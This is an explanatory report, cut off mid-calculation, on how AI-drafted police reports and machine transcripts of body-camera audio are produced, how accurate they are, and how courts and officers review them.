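# AI-Drafted Transcripts and Police Reports as Evidence

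## What the records are and how cases use them

An AI-drafted police report is an account of an incident that a language model writes from recorded speech or from facts an officer supplies. The officer then edits and signs it. The speech usually comes from the officer's body-worn camera, which records sound as well as video. Axon, which makes the Taser and dominates the American body-camera market, introduced the best-known drafting tool, Draft One, in April 2024. Software that only transcribes speech is older, and police and courts also use it for interviews, phone calls and hearings for which nobody drafts a report.

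AI drafting matters to courts because they rely on the police reports it produces. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors, judges and defense lawyers all work from it, and most of them were not at the scene.

### Four objects

Suppose two men fight outside a corner shop. When an officer arrives, the clerk points at one of them and tells her, "He shoved him first." That moment ends up in four different records, and many disputes over AI-drafted evidence are about which of the four someone is relying on.

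The **recording** is the camera's file of sound and picture, including the clerk's words, the traffic noise and the pointing arm. The **machine transcript** is the text that automatic speech recognition (ASR) software produces from the sound. It contains the four words and a speaker label, but not the gesture. The **first draft** is the narrative as the language model produced it, before any editing. Because a narrative has to identify people, the model might write that the clerk stated the suspect had pushed the victim first. The **signed report** is the version the officer adopts as the official account, whether she confirmed that sentence, corrected it or failed to notice it.

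The clerk never said "suspect" or "victim". Draft One works from audio, so its input lacks the gesture that shows who "he" was, and the software fills the gap from the rest of the conversation. Even a perfect transcript would not have included the gesture. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, treats speech recognition and report drafting as separate steps, and anyone checking a report has to check each one separately. According to Axon's *Draft One Product Card*, the software can also turn audio that mixes English and Spanish into an English draft, so the report may give a witness's words in a translation that no interpreter made.

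Other versions may exist between the first draft and the signed report. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), officers can either copy the narrative out or submit it through Axon's own records software for a supervisor to review. In Aurora, Colorado, a police spokesman told the Denver newspaper Westword that officers typically paste the draft into a Word document, edit it there and then move it into the department's records system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, examined reports, policies and software settings from departments that use Draft One and found that it is often impossible to tell which parts of a report the software wrote and which the officer wrote.

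### One arrest and the people who read about it

Suppose the officer arrests the man the clerk pointed at, for misdemeanor assault. Her report goes to a prosecutor, who decides whether to charge him and with what. In a murder case, the prosecutor would also have detectives, forensic results and perhaps a grand jury. In a shoving match, the prosecutor may have only the report and the footage. Ferguson argues that the officer's version has its most direct influence in misdemeanors and low-level felonies that get little further investigation.

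A judge reads the report next. Because the officer made the arrest without a warrant, the judge must soon decide whether there was probable cause, a reasonable basis to believe that the man committed the offense. If she had asked for a warrant, the judge would have made that decision before the arrest. The judge usually works on paper, from a sworn account that repeats or attaches the report. In *Cops are using AI to write reports*, an Associated Press investigation by Murphy and O'Brien (2024), Ferguson said that the report is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees, especially for misdemeanors. The report also informs the bail decision, which determines whether the man waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. A statement in the report that he started the fight puts him at a disadvantage.

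The prosecutor then offers a plea deal, say a lesser charge and no jail time, and the defense lawyer reads the report to judge how a trial would go. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026), by two professors of criminology and criminal justice, notes that nearly all criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account used to resolve a case. It cites a 2019 Pew Research Center analysis that found only 2% of federal defendants go to trial. The sentence about who shoved whom outside the shop will probably never be tested in cross-examination. If it is wrong, somebody has to catch it by comparing the report with the footage before the man pleads guilty.

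This weakness existed long before language models. Officers have always misremembered, abbreviated and shaded their accounts, and Ferguson told the AP that it remains an open question whether human or machine drafts are more reliable. Body-camera footage gives the defense a check it didn't have when the only source was an officer's notebook, but only if a lawyer gets the footage in time and watches it. A busy lawyer has little reason to watch it when the report reads fluently and looks complete.

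If the case goes to trial, perhaps a year later, the officer rereads her report to get the details right. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that officers typically rely in court on reports they wrote soon after the event. The defense reads the same report for places where her testimony departs from it. Both uses assume that the report preserves what she remembered at the time. When software drafts the report from the camera recording, she may read its version before she has written down her own recollection. An Oklahoma City sergeant who tried Draft One after a search for suspects told the AP, approvingly, that the draft included another officer's mention of the color of the suspects' car, which the sergeant did not remember hearing. The detail may well have been right, but a sergeant who repeats it on the stand is passing on what the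 recording contains, and a jury could easily take it for memory.

People outside the courtroom also use police reports. The Federation of American Scientists lists insurers deciding who was liable for a crash, investigators looking into complaints against officers, and people compiling crime statistics.

### The legal terms

Authentication means showing that an item of evidence is what the party offering it says it is. For body-camera footage, the officer who wore the camera can usually do this by testifying that the video shows what happened. For a machine transcript, someone must also show that the text matches the audio.

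Chain of custody is the documented history of who held an item of evidence and what they did to it. For a digital file, this is mostly system logs and a hash value, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they change. A gap in the chain more often weakens the evidence than leads a court to exclude it.

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of its contents. Courts restrict it, with many exceptions, because nobody could cross-examine the speaker when the statement was made. The officer's report is hearsay if the prosecution offers it to prove who started the fight, and the clerk's remark inside it is a second layer of hearsay.

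The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution entitles a criminal defendant to confront the witnesses against them, normally by cross-examination. In general, the prosecution therefore cannot introduce a statement that someone made to help build the case unless that person testifies.

Disclosure, called discovery in the United States, is the duty to give the other side relevant material before trial. American prosecutors must also hand over evidence that favors the defense. How much else they must disclose, and how early, varies considerably by state.

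Hearsay limits and the right to confront witnesses protect a defendant mainly at trial. At an American criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to call the officer to testify instead of just giving the jury her report. Before trial, the report can stand in for her testimony. Judges can generally consider hearsay when deciding on warrants, bail and sentences, and a defendant who pleads guilty gives up the right to confront witnesses.

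### Three roles for a machine text

How a court treats machine-generated text depends on how a party uses it. In the most limited use, the text helps jurors follow a recording. The prosecution plays the footage while jurors read along on a transcript, and the recording remains the evidence. An objection then concerns whether the transcript matches the audio, which anyone in the courtroom can check by listening again.

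An officer who signs a report adopts it as her own statement, and the department treats it that way, even though software may have composed most of the sentences. A Boulder police spokeswoman told Westword that every report remains "100 percent the responsibility" of the officer who authors it. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told the AP that district attorneys never want an officer to testify, "The AI wrote that, I didn't." Adoption gives the defense a person to question, but it does not establish that the officer checked each sentence against what she saw. Cross-examination about an adopted report largely concerns that checking.

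Third, a party may offer the machine's output as evidence in its own right, with no human vouching for its content. This could happen if the recording of an interview has disappeared and only the transcript survives, or if the defense offers the first draft to show that the officer signed a different account from the one the software produced. The argument is then mainly about the process, including which software was used, what input it received, how often it makes errors, and who can explain it to a judge.

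A single text can move between these roles. If someone deletes the video, the transcript that helped jurors follow the clerk's voice becomes proof of what the clerk said. A lawyer who wants to challenge or rely on the transcript first has to establish how the other side intends to use it.

### Who sells the tools and who uses them

Draft One is the market leader. Its main American rivals are Truleo, which makes Field Notes, and Policereports.ai. The COPS Office, which supports community policing within the US Justice Department, reported in January 2025 that Axon built Draft One on OpenAI's ChatGPT technology and that Truleo's product runs on Amazon's Bedrock service. Some tools don't start from a recording. The Federation of American Scientists describes systems into which officers type the facts and others that interview the officer aloud, and says some officers use public chatbots. When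 officers use a public chatbot, the department may have no first draft on file and no record that software was involved.

In England and Wales, witness statements serve many of the same purposes. The witness signs a written account and declares that it is true, and a court can accept it in place of live testimony if the other side agrees. British police have tools that draft these statements from a recorded conversation. The person who signs the draft may be a shop clerk or a crime victim, with no training in checking such an account and little reason to doubt one that a police officer presents.

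Nobody publishes an exact count of users, but Fradella and White put the number of American departments using Draft One in the hundreds as of December 2026, out of more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies. That is a small share of agencies, though probably a larger share of officers, since about three quarters of agencies employ fewer than 25 officers. Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, found a "small but growing number" of departments in that state using AI for reports.

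Axon's own figures suggest faster growth but measure different things. Axon (2025) said in April that Draft One had contributed to more than 100,000 incident reports. On Axon's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company's president said that nearly all large American agencies now include AI in their purchases, and that AI bookings had risen 140% in a year. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records about $750 million in bookings for the AI Era Plan, which bundles several products. Axon also sells AI features for translation and policy look-up, so neither the bookings nor the purchases show how many officers draft reports with Draft One.

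Departments also allow AI drafting in different kinds of cases. When the AP visited in 2024, Oklahoma City allowed Draft One only for minor incidents without an arrest, while Lafayette, Indiana, allowed it for all cases. San Francisco's pilot covered citations and lower-level cases, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). Such limits keep the software away from the most serious charges, but San Francisco's rule still allows it in the minor cases where the report matters most and a trial is least likely.

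Departments want to save officers' time. One survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists found that 62% of officers spend more than two hours a day on reports and 14% spend more than four. Many forces cannot fill their vacancies. In a 2025 survey by the trade site Police1, which Axios cites, about 75% of officers said understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reports that Michigan departments struggling to staff basic functions had turned to Draft One, which Axon advertises as halving writing time. Some vendors have claimed savings of 80% to 90%, although the most rigorous study the Federation of American Scientists could find detected none. Users also told the COPS Office that the reports are clearer and capture speech the officer did not notice or does not remember.

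## How a recording becomes a draft report

The officer from the corner shop uploads her camera footage, and within minutes software turns the sound into text. She opens the file, picks the incident type from a menu and asks for a draft. The software passes the text to a language model, along with instructions that the vendor wrote and does not publish. The model returns a first-person narrative in the usual police report style, with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill.

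Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, most of whom work for Axon, describe this sequence from the vendor's side in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025). They do not use the name Draft One, but their system comes from the same company and has the same gaps. They acknowledge that vehicles, radio chatter and people talking over one another cause errors in the transcript, and that the software sometimes assigns one speaker's words to another. The language model receives only this transcript, so if a wrong word happens to make sense, nothing in the model's input shows that it is wrong.

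### What the microphone picks up

A body-worn camera sits on the officer's uniform, so it tends to record her more clearly than the people she talks to. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), which examined police footage with speech recognition software, warns that this can make transcripts of civilians' speech less accurate when a scene is noisy or moving. Overlapping speech also lowered accuracy. These conditions are typical of the tense, complicated incidents that police managers most want to review.

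The microphone also picks up speech unrelated to the incident. Suppose that while the clerk is talking, the officer's radio carries a dispatcher's description of a man with a knife three streets away. The description appears in the transcript like any other line, and a language model may write it into the account of what happened in the shop. In the 2024 ACLU paper, Stanley cites customer reports, collected by the trade publication IPVM, that Draft One does worse in loud places and when radio chatter cuts in. He also raises the possibility that an officer who searched someone without good grounds might later find a justification in background audio that she never heard at the time.

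The software misses details such as a split lip, the smell of alcohol or the distance between two men unless somebody mentions them. According to Resch's *Generative Suspicion*, a guide for defense lawyers that draws on Ferguson's research, Axon tries to address this in its own guide by telling officers to "narrate out loud" during an encounter and to "echo back" what suspects say. This gets more into the transcript, but it also makes the officer's running commentary a source for her own report. If she says "he's squaring up to me," the words go into the transcript whether or not he was.

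Noise reduction can make a recording clearer to people but its transcript worse. Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues found this when they built a transcription system for body-camera audio (*Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, 2026). They think filtering alters fine details of the sound that the recognition software relies on. Similarly, *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) found only a weak link between estimated audio quality and the number of transcription errors.

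### From sound to words

Modern speech recognition systems learn from huge collections of recordings paired with transcripts. Given a new recording, they produce the sequence of words that best fits both the sounds and the patterns of language they have learned. When the sound is poor, they rely more on the language patterns, so their mistakes often read as normal sentences. For example, a system might transcribe a clerk's "He shoved him first" as "He shoved in first," because the two sound almost identical when spoken quickly. The transcript would then describe an argument about the line at the counter instead of an assault.

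*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) examines transcription errors one by one. The study used five-minute extracts of speech from thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, recorded in a quiet room with microphones worn at the neck. It transcribed them with CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's widely used open-source recognizer Whisper. About 10% of the transcript content was wrong. Most of the errors were substitutions, and 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning, although not every such change would matter to a case.

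About half of the substitutions made no sense in context, so a reader has a chance of noticing them. "Gurmukhi," the Punjabi script, became "good monkey." The dangerous ones are the 26.5% that made sense, sounded like what the speaker had said and meant something else. By the study's counts, there were roughly 200 of these errors in a little over an hour of speech, or about three a minute, in conditions far better than those on a street. "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that." The software swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage 17 times, as when "both of us" became "both of you." Even the researchers, who have extensive phonetic training, missed several errors on early passes.

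The software also joined one speaker's two unfinished remarks, "I don't know- pop culture is-", into a complete sentence, "I don't know what pop culture is." In a witness interview, a lawyer may want to ask about the points where the witness broke off. Elsewhere the software skipped eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words, without marking the gap.

### Word error rate

Researchers and vendors usually sum up accuracy in a single number. Word error rate compares the machine transcript with a careful human transcript of the same recording, called the reference:

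Word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words the speakers said. "He shoved in first" has one substitution in four words, so its rate is 25%.

In a 1,000-word interview, a witness says, "He did not threaten me." The software drops "not" and gets every other word right. Its error rate is only 0.1%, but the transcript now contains an accusation the witness never made. In a second interview of the same length, the software drops fifty "ums" and gets every meaningful word right. Its error rate is 5%, fifty times higher, but the errors don't affect anyone's case.

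The best-known weakness of the measure is that it treats every word as equal, but it has others that matter to lawyers. Speaker labels do not count, so a transcript with every word right and every line under the wrong person's name has an error rate of 0%. Researchers often leave out passages that no human can make out, which is where software is most likely to guess. For a silent recording, N is zero and the formula gives no answer, however much text the software invents. The rate is an average, so a transcript with 5% errors overall might have 2% for the officer and 15% for the clerk.

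Figures from different studies may not be comparable either, because researchers first standardize spellings and numbers, and their choices can change the result considerably. For example, transcribing the police radio code "ten four" as "10-4" counts as a match under some rules and an error under others.

### Accuracy on police audio

Harrington and colleagues report that in November 2026 the best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, had an average word error rate of about 4.4%. The leaderboard uses curated recordings, and the few published tests on police audio give much less consistent results.

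Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, ran two leading open speech recognizers on police radio from Baltimore and Chicago. Senthil and Fokoué (2026), in *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, tested a much smaller model on body-camera video, before and after extra training on similar footage. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested recent models on body-camera footage that British police forces and news outlets published.

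| Study | Software | Audio | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaparala and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | Police radio, two cities | 37% and 44% |
| Chaparala and colleagues | Qwen3-ASR | Police radio, two cities | 36% and 34% |
| Vishnoi and colleagues | WhisperX (large-v3) | Eight clips, half from body cameras | 32% |
| Senthil and Fokoué | Whisper-base | Six body-camera files | 62%, or 37% after extra training |
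| Mustafa and Husain | Four systems from 2026 | 27 published UK body-camera recordings | 6% to 14% |

The high figures need some discounting because radio audio is harder to transcribe than audio from a camera microphone, Whisper-base is a small model, and Vishnoi and colleagues calculated their rate on a reference transcript of only 484 words, a few minutes of talk. The low figures need discounting too. Mustafa and Husain left out unintelligible speech, and their human annotators corrected a Whisper transcript, which may favor software that makes similar choices. Some of the models may also have been trained on this public footage. Even so, Mustafa and Husain's results suggest that the best current software can transcribe real police footage fairly well, at least when the words are audible.

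Accuracy also depends heavily on the type of call. In Senthil and Fokoué's test files, the rate ranged from about 38% at simple traffic stops to 79% at crash scenes. The untrained model reduced "on North Ammon Road headed south" to "on Am south," which loses the location but still looks like a note.

It would help if the software flagged the passages it had probably got wrong. Recognizers calculate a confidence score, which Chaparala and colleagues tried using to discard bad transcripts. On nearly 24 hours of Baltimore radio, Qwen3-ASR got about 39% of the words wrong, and the usual confidence cut-off removed about four minutes of audio. A separate language model that judged whether each transcript was plausible for police radio did better, though it still let through many bad ones.

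None of these tests covers Draft One. Kulkarni and colleagues say Axon's system can work with several speech recognition models but do not name them. A defense lawyer therefore cannot look up an error rate for the software behind a particular report, and last year's figure may describe a model the vendor has since replaced.

### Text where nobody spoke

Speech recognizers can also write sentences that no one said. Koenecke and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), they found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions, and roughly 38% of those cases included something potentially harmful or misleading. Recordings with long pauses were more prone to these errors. This matters for police footage, which can run for minutes with no sound except footsteps and a car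 engine.

Later tests have used recordings with no speech. In 2025 Barański and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such inputs. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested 4,421 real clips that a speech detector had marked as empty, and every OpenAI version of Whisper produced text for every clip. More than half of large-v3's output was stock phrases from a known list, so a filter can remove much of it once a clip is known to be blank. Newer recognizers do better, but *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that they still produced text for 25% to 35% of noise-only files, while a system specially trained to recognize uncertainty did so for 4.5%.

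General-purpose models that accept audio show the same split. *HalluAudio* (2026) describes a recording with no intelligible speech, for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." By contrast, *MECAT* (2025) includes an appendix on silent clips in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported no speech. The appendix covers only two clips, so it shows that newer models can get this right but not how often they do.

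Unclear speech may be a bigger practical problem than silence, because readers expect the transcript to have words there. Harrington and colleagues marked 69 passages in their recordings as unintelligible. The software produced words for 57 of them (83%) and skipped the other 12 without indicating that speech was missing.

The usual safeguard against invented words is a detector that passes only the stretches it identifies as speech to the recognizer. But in Vishnoi and colleagues' system, the detector feeding the transcription step missed about 23% of the speech. A stricter setting reduces invented words but loses more real ones, and a department that buys a finished product probably doesn't know that someone chose the setting.

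### Dialect and accent

The best-known figures on race come from Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, which tested five commercial systems. According to *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it came from how the systems handled pronunciation.

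Those systems are long out of date, and error rates have since fallen for everyone, but the ratio between groups has not necessarily improved. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 9.4% for white speakers and 10.2% for Black speakers, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version of the newer Qwen3-ASR had rates of 2.8% and 8.5%. The newer system is more accurate for a Black witness than Whisper is, but its error rate is still about three times as high as for a white witness.

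Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested how two features of speech affect transcription errors, running five systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are," as in "She happy," raised errors across the whole utterance, while shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test," mainly affected the word itself. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. In an earlier example that Mojarad and Tang cite, "be comin'," which in African American English describes something that happens regularly, can be transcribed as "became," an error with obvious legal consequences.

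Accents show a similar pattern. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of English speech, many of them recordings of second-language speakers. The gap between mainstream and minority accents narrowed significantly in only two of the eight collections, and some newer systems did much worse on a minority accent than their predecessors. The study did not cover African American English, so it supports the race findings only indirectly. It gives departments a reason to test again after an update instead of assuming that the new version is better for everyone they record.

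### Who said it

The software labels speakers separately from transcribing the words. It finds stretches of speech, groups those with similar voices and gives each group a label such as "Speaker 1." It then matches the labels to the words by time. In Vishnoi and colleagues' system, each word goes to the speaker whose stretch overlaps it longest or, if no stretch overlaps it, to the nearest speaker within a set interval.

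If an officer asks a suspect, "So you pushed him?" and another man a few feet away shouts "Yeah!", a transcript that attributes the "Yeah" to the suspect contains a confession he didn't make, even if every word is correct.

Vishnoi and colleagues measured a speaker-labelling error of 44.7%, made up of speech the software missed (23.0 points), noise it treated as speech (14.0 points) and confusion between speakers (7.7 points). The software attributed 9.7% of the words in the transcript to the wrong person. Mustafa and Husain used coarser labels, classing each utterance as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else. Their four systems got 27.7% to 47.6% of utterances wrong, including those they missed altogether. The best of the four had a word error rate of only 5.7%, so a transcript can have nearly all the right words and still be unreliable about who said them.

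Some products use a language model to correct spelling, grammar and speaker labels in the transcript before anyone sees it. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, point to research in which this step added more errors than it removed when the model had no special training for the task. Such corrections are hard to spot afterward because they look like good English.

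### The vendor's instructions

Along with the transcript, the language model receives a prompt, the text that sets its task. The vendor writes most of the prompt. Kulkarni and colleagues say that Axon's contains detailed instructions on the quality of the draft and on safety, but they do not reproduce it. In a webinar that Stanley quotes, an Axon executive told prosecutors that the company builds "a law enforcement layer" on top of OpenAI's model, and that this layer covers what a good report looks like, what to include or leave out, and when to ask the officer for more.

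The same executive said, "We turn off all the creativity, so that it sticks to the facts." He was probably referring to a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Turning it down makes the output more predictable but does not check it against the recording, so a model with no randomness will still repeat a transcription error.

Resch reports that officers choose from a menu of 12 crime types and also select the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. Kulkarni and colleagues say that the system deliberately keeps these details out of the drafting step so that a felony label cannot influence the narrative. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of it. An expert could test the claim by drafting from the same recording several times with different menu choices.

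The instructions also affect wording. According to Resch, drafting systems replace some words with "more objective" alternatives, so the words people used may not appear in the report. Calder and colleagues add that the built-in safeguards of general-purpose models may remove swearing. The exact words can be the central issue in a threats case or a charge of resisting an officer.

### The narrative and its gaps

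Besides working out who "he" was, the model has to deal with a speaker's doubts. Suppose the clerk says, "It was him, I think, the one in gray, well, they were both at it." A model could reasonably summarize this as "The clerk identified the man in the gray jacket as the aggressor." That summary leaves out the clerk's doubt and the suggestion that both men were fighting. A check for invented facts might well pass it anyway, because every word is close to something the clerk said.

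Axon's main protection against missing information is the bracketed gap. Where the transcript lacks a detail the report needs, such as a description of an injury, the model writes an INSERT statement, and the officer must edit each one before continuing. This works for information that is plainly absent but does little for a wrong word that fits, as in "He shoved in first," because nothing is missing and so no bracket appears.

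In tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, officers who used the finished product rated its drafts 4.46 out of 5 on average and estimated that it saved them about 22 minutes a report, but the independent trial found no time saving. The researchers also gave 24 experts 113 pairs of reports in a double-blind comparison, with one report in each pair written with the system and one without. Reports written with the system scored higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

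This is decent evidence that the software helps officers write clearer reports, but not that the reports are accurate, because none of the scales measured whether a report matched the recording. The coherence result also has a downside, since a reader has fewer reasons to stop at an error in a smooth report.

### What the errors do to a case

Calder and colleagues identified 15 police tasks in England and Wales that language models could take on, from transcribing interviews to summarizing a case for prosecutors. They also identified 17 risks, with 42 examples of how a case might be harmed. Their test is whether an error makes a case go forward or stop when it shouldn't.

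An invented detail in a witness statement may make a weak case look strong enough to charge. In a strong case, the defense may find the invented detail and use it to cast doubt on a truthful witness. Calder and colleagues give an example from a trial of a statement-writing tool in Hertfordshire, where the draft said a woman had average height and brown hair although nobody had described her in the interview.

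Other examples involve no false statement. Police officers' accounts of the same incident are often similar already, and a language model could make them nearly identical, which the defense could use to suggest that the officers colluded. A draft may also tone down the distress in a victim's account. The paper does not estimate how often any of this happens, and several of its examples are of uses that forces have not yet adopted. It is most useful as a checklist for someone reading a particular statement.

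### Adding the picture

Much of the trouble comes from working with sound alone, so the obvious next step is software that also uses the video. Mustafa and Husain tested such models on 27 recordings from 16 UK police forces, 118 minutes in all, and know of no earlier published test on police footage. They compared three general-purpose models released in 2026 with their own system, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the events in every output into 16 types, such as handcuffing, Taser use or a roadside search.

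The researchers checked whether the footage supported each event a system reported. Depending on the system, between 13.6% and 29.5% of the events were unsupported, and the researchers' own system had the lowest rate. Performance dropped on long recordings and was worst where shouting or crowd noise dominated. The researchers concluded that a person would have to check every output against the footage before it entered a record.

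The percentages depend on another AI model, which judged whether each event appeared in the footage. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 96 of a sample of 100 events. Only 25 of those events were unsupported, and the model wrongly accepted one of them. Because 25 is a small sample, the researchers calculate that the model's true rate of wrongly accepting unsupported events could be nearly one in five. The footage also came mostly from news outlets and overrepresents serious incidents, so the figures do not predict the error rate on an ordinary shift. No police force has used the system. Adding video would let software register the clerk's pointing arm, but the software could also report a shove that never took place.

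### The vendor's other products

The company that writes the hidden instructions may also make equipment that appears in the report. Axon, for example, sells Tasers, cameras, drones and license plate readers. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that this gives vendors a reason to influence what reports contain. A report on a Taser incident is evidence about the officer and may also be evidence about how well the Taser worked.

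As a precedent, Stanley cites a training slide from Vigilant Solutions, a maker of license plate readers, that advised officers to leave the use of the equipment out of their reports if they could. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now sells an AI report-writing product. Vigilant had to persuade officers, but Stanley argues that a company that controls the AI's prompt could omit the same information without their knowledge. He compares this with Volkswagen's engine software, which detected emissions tests and cheated on them.

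Stanley doubts that any vendor is doing this yet, and he offers no example of a slanted draft. Vendors also have commercial reasons to avoid it, since discovery in a single lawsuit could expose such an instruction and endanger every report the product had helped to write. His argument is strongest as a reason for disclosure, because defendants currently cannot rule the possibility out.

Neither company appears to have answered this argument publicly. Axon has given a general statement on Draft One, stressing transparency and accountability, to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which asks companies to respond to criticism. A department could check for itself by staging two recordings that differ only in whether the officer uses a Taser or a baton, running both through the software and comparing the drafts. It could repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the prompt.

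## Reviewing and signing a draft

The officer from the corner shop now has a draft on her screen. She is the person best placed to notice if it contains the mishearing "He shoved in first," because she was there. Whenever errors come up, vendors and police chiefs respond that an officer checks and signs every draft. That is reassuring only if officers catch the errors on an ordinary night, with other calls waiting.

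### What the software requires

According to the May 2026 edition of Axon's guide, Draft One first shows the officer a preview of the draft. She can discard it or insert it into her report, where she edits it next to the transcript and the video. Before she can finish, she has to get past several safeguards, and her department decides how strict most of them are.

The officer cannot submit the report while any bracketed gap remains. The software checks only whether the brackets are still there, so she can submit it after typing in the missing detail or, as EFF (2025) points out, after deleting the bracket.

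Some departments also have Draft One plant obvious errors in the text. These appear only after the officer inserts the draft, and she cannot copy or submit the narrative until she removes them. Removing one shows that she looked at that sentence, but an officer who is skimming can catch an obvious error and still miss one like "He shoved in first." The Federation of American Scientists also notes that the planted errors are unlike the ones language models tend to make, so they may not help much, though nobody will know without a test.

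A department can set a minimum amount of editing. If an officer changes too little, the software either refuses to submit the report or shows a pop-up that recommends more changes but lets her continue. Both versions measure how much text has changed, so she could reach the minimum by rewording the opening paragraph without touching the sentence about who pushed whom. An officer whose draft is already accurate would still have to change something to reach the minimum.

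Departments can also restrict Draft One by incident type, charge level or whether there was an arrest. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida allows it only for incidents without a criminal charge, and many of the reports EFF obtained from that office concerned mental health calls and domestic disputes. Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, opened it to deputies in early 2026 for some preliminary reports, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, a local newspaper. Such restrictions do not reduce the number of errors per draft, but they keep errors out of cases where they could send someone to jail, without relying on anyone to notice them.

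Finally she types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and believes it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events." The department can reword this statement, and some states now require one like it. The procedure has a gap, though, because Axon lets officers copy up to 250 characters at a time, to a total of half the draft, before the prompt to sign appears. The sentence about the shove is much shorter than 250 characters, so she could copy it before signing.

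A supervisor then approves or rejects the report. A sergeant who was not at the shop can see that a report lacks a witness's phone number or never explains the grounds for an arrest, but he has to play the footage to find out that the clerk's words differed from those in the report.

### Settings that departments turn off

Public records show that some departments have loosened these controls. The investigative journalist Tekendra Parmar, writing for *Mother Jones*, found that some agencies had turned off the tools that identify AI-written reports and that many departments trying Draft One did not disclose its use. Parmar discussed the findings on public radio in Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025). According to the Florida news site FlaglerLive, the departments in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, both early showcases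 for the product, switched off the default disclosures.

A sergeant in Frederick, Colorado, emailed Axon that the department could identify its AI-drafted reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after turning it off. Campbell, California, kept the disclosure on, according to a settings page that EFF obtained.

A disclosure line at the foot of a report helps whoever checks the work afterward, though it does not make anybody read the report more carefully. A sergeant who knows that software wrote the first draft can compare the important sentences with the video, and an auditor can search for the phrase and draw a sample. Axon now offers usage reports that count each officer's drafts, which help with managing the software but do not label the report the sergeant is reading.

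Less is public about the planted errors and the minimum edits. Axon says "some organizations" have configured them, so a department can use Draft One without either. EFF also found that Axon had told the Frederick police about a bug that let officers get around the guardrails on at least three occasions.

### Why careful readers miss errors

People tend to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it, which researchers call automation bias. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an RTI International podcast episode funded by the COPS Office, Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, describes how this bias develops. He says users watch a new tool closely, then get comfortable, and eventually follow it the way drivers follow a navigation app down a road they know is wrong.

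Reviewing a draft requires less recall than writing a report. An officer who writes "the clerk pointed at the man in gray" has to recall what the clerk did. She can approve the same sentence in a draft just by finding nothing wrong with it, and language models rarely write sentences that look wrong.

The Federation of American Scientists describes a test in which Carnegie Mellon University researchers asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. Officers on duty might do better, since the participants had no real case at stake and no training in editing AI text. But officers on duty might also do worse, since the participants knew they were supposed to correct the reports and officers on patrol get no such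 notice.

In the same project, researchers gave a drafting tool notes on an assault. The notes gave no reason why nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, but the tool wrote that the victim had refused to go. Police reports often contain that statement, so a reviewer could easily miss the error, and a defense lawyer could use it to suggest that the injury was slight.

### What two checks leave behind

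The number of errors that survive review depends on how many drafts contain errors, how many of those errors officers catch, and how many of the rest supervisors catch. The figures in this example are assumptions because the real rates are unknown.

Suppose a department produces 100 AI-drafted reports a week and 20 of the drafts contain a material error, one that could affect a decision in the case. Officers catch 80% of these errors, or 16, and miss 4. Supervisors catch half of those 4. Two faulty reports in every 100 reach the file, which makes about 104 a year. As a formula:

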